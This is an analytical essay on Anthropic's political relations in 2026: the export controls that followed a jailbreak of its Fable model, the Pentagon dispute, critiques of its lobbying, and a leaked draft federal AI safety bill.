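Still, policy differences left much to officials' judgment. In June they had to decide within hours whether to believe Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) said the company's "recklessness" about vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. By this account, officials had lost confidence in Anthropic's conduct rather than its loyalty to Trump, so a donation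 would not have helped restore their trust.

Anthropic also had grounds for distrust. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). The official and the Anthropic source may both be right, since the administration could have spent hours talking to Anthropic without giving details of the threat.

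Trust therefore seems to have affected how quickly and harshly officials acted more than whether they had a dispute with Anthropic at all. Axios' sources similarly attributed the government's use of such a blunt measure in June to its struggle to keep up with the technology, combined with personality differences.

### Whether Anthropic invested less than its rivals

"Neglect" could mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

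| Possible failing | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Amodei had not read the federal bill text that his staff gave to Congress | Lobbying budget about equal to OpenAI's in 2025 |
| Late investment | Ballard Partners probably came after the Pentagon's label | Republican lobbyists from 2023 |
| Investment in the wrong party | Former Biden officials in prominent jobs | Republican staff and advisers; Democrats won Congress in 2026 |
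| Deliberate refusal | No gift to Trump; Amodei's insistence on voicing disagreement | Public praise for some of the administration's policies |

Amodei did spend time with the administration. Kahn reports that in mid-2025 Amodei joined Trump at a Pennsylvania event on energy, and that he also went on the president's trip to Japan that autumn. Anthropic also took part in a White House event on AI education and signed a related pledge. Amodei told Fortune in October 2025 that the company had "lots of friends in the Trump administration". But according to Kahn, he was not invited to the White House technology dinner in September 2025 or to join Trump's state visit to Britain.

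Amodei put more work into state laws. In December 2026 he published a long account of his lobbying, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He was replying to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that people now had to judge them by their actions.

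Amodei began with SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He says he wrote several alternative structures for the bill himself, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. After SB 53 became law in 2025, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Republicans control the first four, so Anthropic was not relying only on Democrats.

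This is Amodei's description of his own work, given just after he was accused of inaction. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic did not neglect politics in general. It put much of its effort into persuading state legislators while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Any success in the states further annoyed the officials whose trust it is accused of neglecting.

His account supports a narrower criticism about Congress. In October 2026 Politico published draft federal legislation that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, and Amodei admitted that he had never read it. He said it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress. By his own standard, he had not put much effort into a text that legislators could take as Anthropic's view of what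 federal law should be.

Whether Anthropic invested in the wrong party depends on the year, since its Democrats will be more useful from January 2027 than they were in 2025. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, once worked for Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee.

Anthropic's refusal to go along with the administration explains more of the difference between it and its rivals. In an October 2025 interview, Amodei said roughly that Anthropic would speak up when it disagreed, and he accepted that agreeing with officials could help the business. He was not naive in the ordinary sense, because he knew he was giving up an advantage, but he may have underestimated how much he was giving up. Kahn thinks Amodei correctly identified why the administration disliked Anthropic but kept misjudging the danger to the company. Steinhauser also said that the real problem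 was other companies' willingness to do whatever the administration wanted.

### Whether more effort would have changed the outcomes

Albergotti wrote in June that "none of this is necessary", arguing that Anthropic wants to profit from the AI boom and does not oppose the administration's economic goals. He blamed Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, the company's public argument with the Pentagon, and the way it promoted Fable's safety testing. He wrote that Anthropic made its differences with the government seem bigger, when smart companies make theirs seem small.

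He is most persuasive about Fable. Anthropic advertised its safeguards so heavily that officials thought the model was secure, and the jailbreak surprised them. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. But every developer releases models knowing this, because nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic could have made sure that officials understood this before the launch, and could have agreed with them on what to do when someone found a jailbreak.

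Albergotti's argument is weaker for the Pentagon dispute. He called mass surveillance of Americans a theoretical use that the military has no legal authority for. If he is right, a ban in the contract would not have restricted anything the Pentagon could lawfully do, yet it fought hard to remove one. Its officials objected to a supplier setting limits at all, and Anthropic could not have overcome that objection by phrasing its limits more tactfully. The forecast about jobs raises a different problem, because if Amodei believes it, softening it would mean giving the public a less accurate warning.

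Critics who say Anthropic should have invested more in relationships usually don't distinguish between two kinds of effort. The first is courtesy and preparation, such as returning calls quickly, briefing officials before a release, asking before adding organisations to an approved list, and choosing an outside expert whom Republicans would also trust. The second is praise and donations. Anthropic had no principled reason to avoid courtesy and preparation, which might have gained it a few more hours or a less drastic order in June. The commitments it later made to the government suggest that it saw room for improvement.

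Politeness would probably not have spared Anthropic the Pentagon's punishment. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, compared Hegseth's action to the administration's attacks on Harvard, National Public Radio and several law firms. It argued that the government was punishing a company for asserting its rights and was trying to intimidate the other labs. Duffy likewise called the designation a "power play aimed at destroying the company". If these accounts are right, Anthropic would have been punished for refusing however politely it did so. Judge Lin found that the negotiators' exchanges were respectful, which fits this explanation.

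Praise and donations might have done more. Kahn thinks such tactics largely kept other technology giants from becoming targets, although he cites a book by the journalist Maggie Haberman in which Trump privately mocks the executives who flattered him. But those companies already had fewer policy disputes with Trump, and Mark Zuckerberg's efforts did not end the antitrust case against Meta. Sam Altman, who was on good terms with the administration, also failed to talk the Pentagon out of labelling Anthropic.

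The end of the June controls is also weak evidence that outreach works. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. If so, the administration would have had a reason to back down even if relations had stayed bad. This doesn't explain the timing, so Anthropic's negotiators may still have shortened the dispute.

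Closer ties can also make a disappointment worse. The official who said "they screwed us" was speaking about colleagues who had defended Anthropic and then felt foolish. Anthropic had more friends in the administration in June than in February, so it needed to be more careful not to surprise them.

Better access for Anthropic might or might not have helped AI safety more broadly. In May 2026, the White House shelved an oversight order that OpenAI supported, even though OpenAI had the kind of access that Anthropic lacked. A better-connected Anthropic would have added a second supporter, but that may not have been enough to save the order.

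### What the effort would have cost

Steinhauser thinks a change of stance could alienate Anthropic's employees, who matter a great deal because AI researchers are scarce. Kahn reports that employees and recruits see the company's refusal to flatter Trump as one of its attractions. Nobody has published figures on how many would leave if the stance changed, and people often stay in jobs after saying they would quit. Even so, losing a few leading researchers could hurt Anthropic more than a lobbying campaign would help it.

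Many consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Steinhauser expects some of them to leave if Anthropic gives in. But more than a hundred business customers had doubts about working with Anthropic after the Pentagon's label. A bank that depends on Claude may care more about whether the government will switch Claude off than about Amodei's independence.

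The greatest harm could be to the company's credibility. If Amodei praised the president to win a contract, people could reasonably wonder whether he would also slant a safety report to please someone. Donations to Trump would raise the same doubt, and Republicans already have it because of gifts to Anthropic's Democratic allies.

None of these drawbacks applies much to courtesy and preparation. An employee is unlikely to resign because Amodei answered the phone sooner, and officials who get an honest briefing before a release have more reason to believe the company afterwards. The critics' argument is therefore fairly strong for June, but much weaker for the Pentagon dispute, where the efforts most likely to have helped would also have harmed Anthropic the most.

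### Leicht's diagnosis: too much politics

In his late 2025 essay *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argued almost the opposite of the charge of neglect. He thought Anthropic was trying to be a neutral authority on AI's effects, an advocate of particular policies and a political outlier while also building frontier models. He considered these roles intellectually consistent, since someone who saw both the promise and the danger of AI might well take on all of them. But he thought they had begun to undermine each other.

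Leicht valued the role of neutral authority most. Many safety advocates expect governments to act after a "warning shot", a small disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger. Someone has to recognise the event and trace it to AI. A frontier lab can do this better than most outsiders because it sees how people use its models, and labs may never release some of their most capable models. Industry usually has a reason not to raise false alarms, which makes a warning from a lab more believable.

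That advantage shrinks if the lab is known to want a law. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. She believes a neutral lab would issue a warning for 90% of dangerous models and for 5% of safe ones. After a warning, by Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If she suspects that the lab would warn about 40% of safe models to help pass its bill, the same warning raises her estimate to only 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Leicht's point that her suspicion weakens the warning even if the lab is honest. He added that when people discount a lab's findings, the lab has an incentive to publish more alarming ones, which makes people more suspicious.

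Leicht recommended that Anthropic do less advocacy and political positioning. He doubted that its endorsements changed much, because its attempted compromise on SB 1047 failed and SB 53 would probably have passed without it. He also predicted that Anthropic would donate to Public First, which it did a few months later. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* linked the company's political stance to anger among defence officials, though it wrongly described the first donation as creating a super PAC.

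Like the critics who wanted better relations with Trump, he advised against open distance from the administration, which he thought was harmful. But he did not want Anthropic to use better relations to lobby harder, as they did. He called his view tentative and accepted that someone who expected the crucial policy decisions within a few years might prefer advocacy.

Events since then have only partly supported Leicht. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports an expert's opinion that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype", which is the reaction Leicht feared. But according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the announcement of Mythos in April produced a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. They believed the warning even though it came from the lab they trusted least.

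Mythos was an easy case because government agencies could test it themselves. A warning about a near miss inside Anthropic would be much harder for them to check, and Leicht's worry applies mainly to warnings of that kind. The June dispute also complicates his theory, because officials took Anthropic's frightening statements about Mythos seriously but refused to believe its reassurances about the jailbreak. This makes sense if they judged each statement by what the company stood to gain, since a reassurance helps sell the product. In that case, they would still have reason to doubt Anthropic's reassurances if it gave up advocacy.

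One of Leicht's suggestions fits badly with his aim. He suggested that Anthropic's leaders might copy Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave to a super PAC as an individual, leaving the company some plausible deniability. A lab that wants people to believe what it says about danger should be especially careful about political donations that could weaken their trust if discovered.

### The view that isolation did little commercial harm

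By July 2026 Anthropic was isolated in many policy disputes. In *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, Constantin (2026) noted that it was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. It was also the world's most valuable startup, and Constantin argued the two facts were connected. Kahn put its valuation at $965 billion. Even Albergotti conceded that Anthropic might "have the last laugh" as a successful public company dealing with a weakened president.

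Refusing the Pentagon could plausibly have raised Anthropic's valuation, because a company that refuses and survives has shown customers that it keeps its promises when doing so is expensive. But a high valuation does not show that isolation was harmless, because the company might have been worth even more without the disputes. Investors were also paying for very capable models, which Anthropic could have built on good terms with Washington.

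The June order showed how serious the damage could have been. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. An economist at Deutsche Bank said a lasting restriction would be bad news for American technology firms. The government lifted the order after 18 days, and a judge blocked the broadest measures from the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic may have survived because both threats ended early, which it can't rely on happening again.

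Commercial success would not answer the safety critics in any case. A lab could prosper while governments ignored everything it said about risk.

### The view that a lab's lobbying serves the lab

Some critics doubt that giving Anthropic more influence would benefit safety. The conservative version of this criticism resembles Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly. On this view, Anthropic wants strict rules because they keep competitors out.

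Safety advocates make nearly the reverse complaint, that Anthropic weakens rules that would restrict it. They could already cite SB 1047. In 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to remove a proposed state agency and limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. It then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Amodei presents this as an effort to rescue the bill. His critics object that Anthropic got most of what it wanted and still would not support the bill.

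The draft bill that leaked on 16 October 2026 gave them better evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and found it much weaker in several respects:

- Outside evaluators would check companies for catastrophic risks, but they could certify themselves and would not have to meet any federal standard. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
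- To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- States would lose their frontier AI laws and the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not write stronger standards later, so only Congress could respond to new dangers.

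Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules for security at AI companies and provisions for AI systems that escape control or automate AI research. But in June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the October draft made him "viscerally angry". Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the lab with the strongest reputation for promoting safety was now on the defensive.

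Cimino replied that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's framework in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and making sure that labs can shut down their models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the planned revision. But Cimino defended the role of the courts. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse.

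Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected that comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and defend its decision in court afterwards. He pointed out that it had already done so with Fable 5, but had improvised, and that a formal procedure would be better. He also objected that the lab would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

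The June order makes the draft harder to interpret. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its main product, so it has a selfish reason to want judges involved. But the danger of political abuse is also real, and judicial review would protect Anthropic's rivals too. Fear of abuse does not explain why the draft required judges to weigh only the harms of blocking a model, or why it let evaluators certify themselves. But Anthropic has also backed state laws that bind it and that hurt its standing with the White House, which a company pursuing only its short-term interests probably would not have done.

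Amodei's December post also showed how differently people interpreted the same lobbying. According to 凤凰网, one social media user asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws and accused him of trying to control who may develop AI. Safety advocates had complained that he was not pushing hard enough. If either side is right about his motives, teaching Anthropic to be better at politics would benefit the company more than the public.

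### Evidence that could separate the diagnoses

These explanations lead to different expectations about what should happen next.

| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little relationship-building | Officials treat Anthropic better after it builds ties, with its policies unchanged | Treatment improves only when Anthropic gives way |
| Too much politics | Officials believe a finding less when it carries Anthropic's name | They react to the evidence and ignore the name |
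| Little commercial harm from isolation | Few customers leave during disputes, and sales keep pace with rivals' | Lost contracts and lower sales abroad |
| Lobbying that serves the lab | Anthropic weakens rules whenever they would restrict its own models | It supports such rules at a real cost to itself |

The summer's events can't settle the first of these, because Anthropic gave Lutnick new safeguards and other commitments while also building ties with him. Another refusal would be a better test. If Anthropic again turns down something an official wants, and that official cancels a contract without trying to punish the company more widely, the new relationships may be part of the reason.

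Leicht's claim would be easier to test with an experiment like Kalla and Broockman's. Researchers could give congressional staff the same report of a dangerous incident and randomly attribute it to Anthropic, a university or a government institute. They could also test a reassuring report to see whether staff discount good news from a company more heavily than bad news.

Outsiders will struggle to judge Anthropic's motives as long as it lobbies in private. The public saw the October draft only because someone leaked it. Amodei said he would probably publish the text of any bill that Anthropic seriously wanted Congress to pass. He also expects the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and plans to lobby in person in the states and in Washington. A published bill that let the government quickly stop one of Anthropic's own models would be good evidence against the view that the company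 lobbies mainly for its own benefit.
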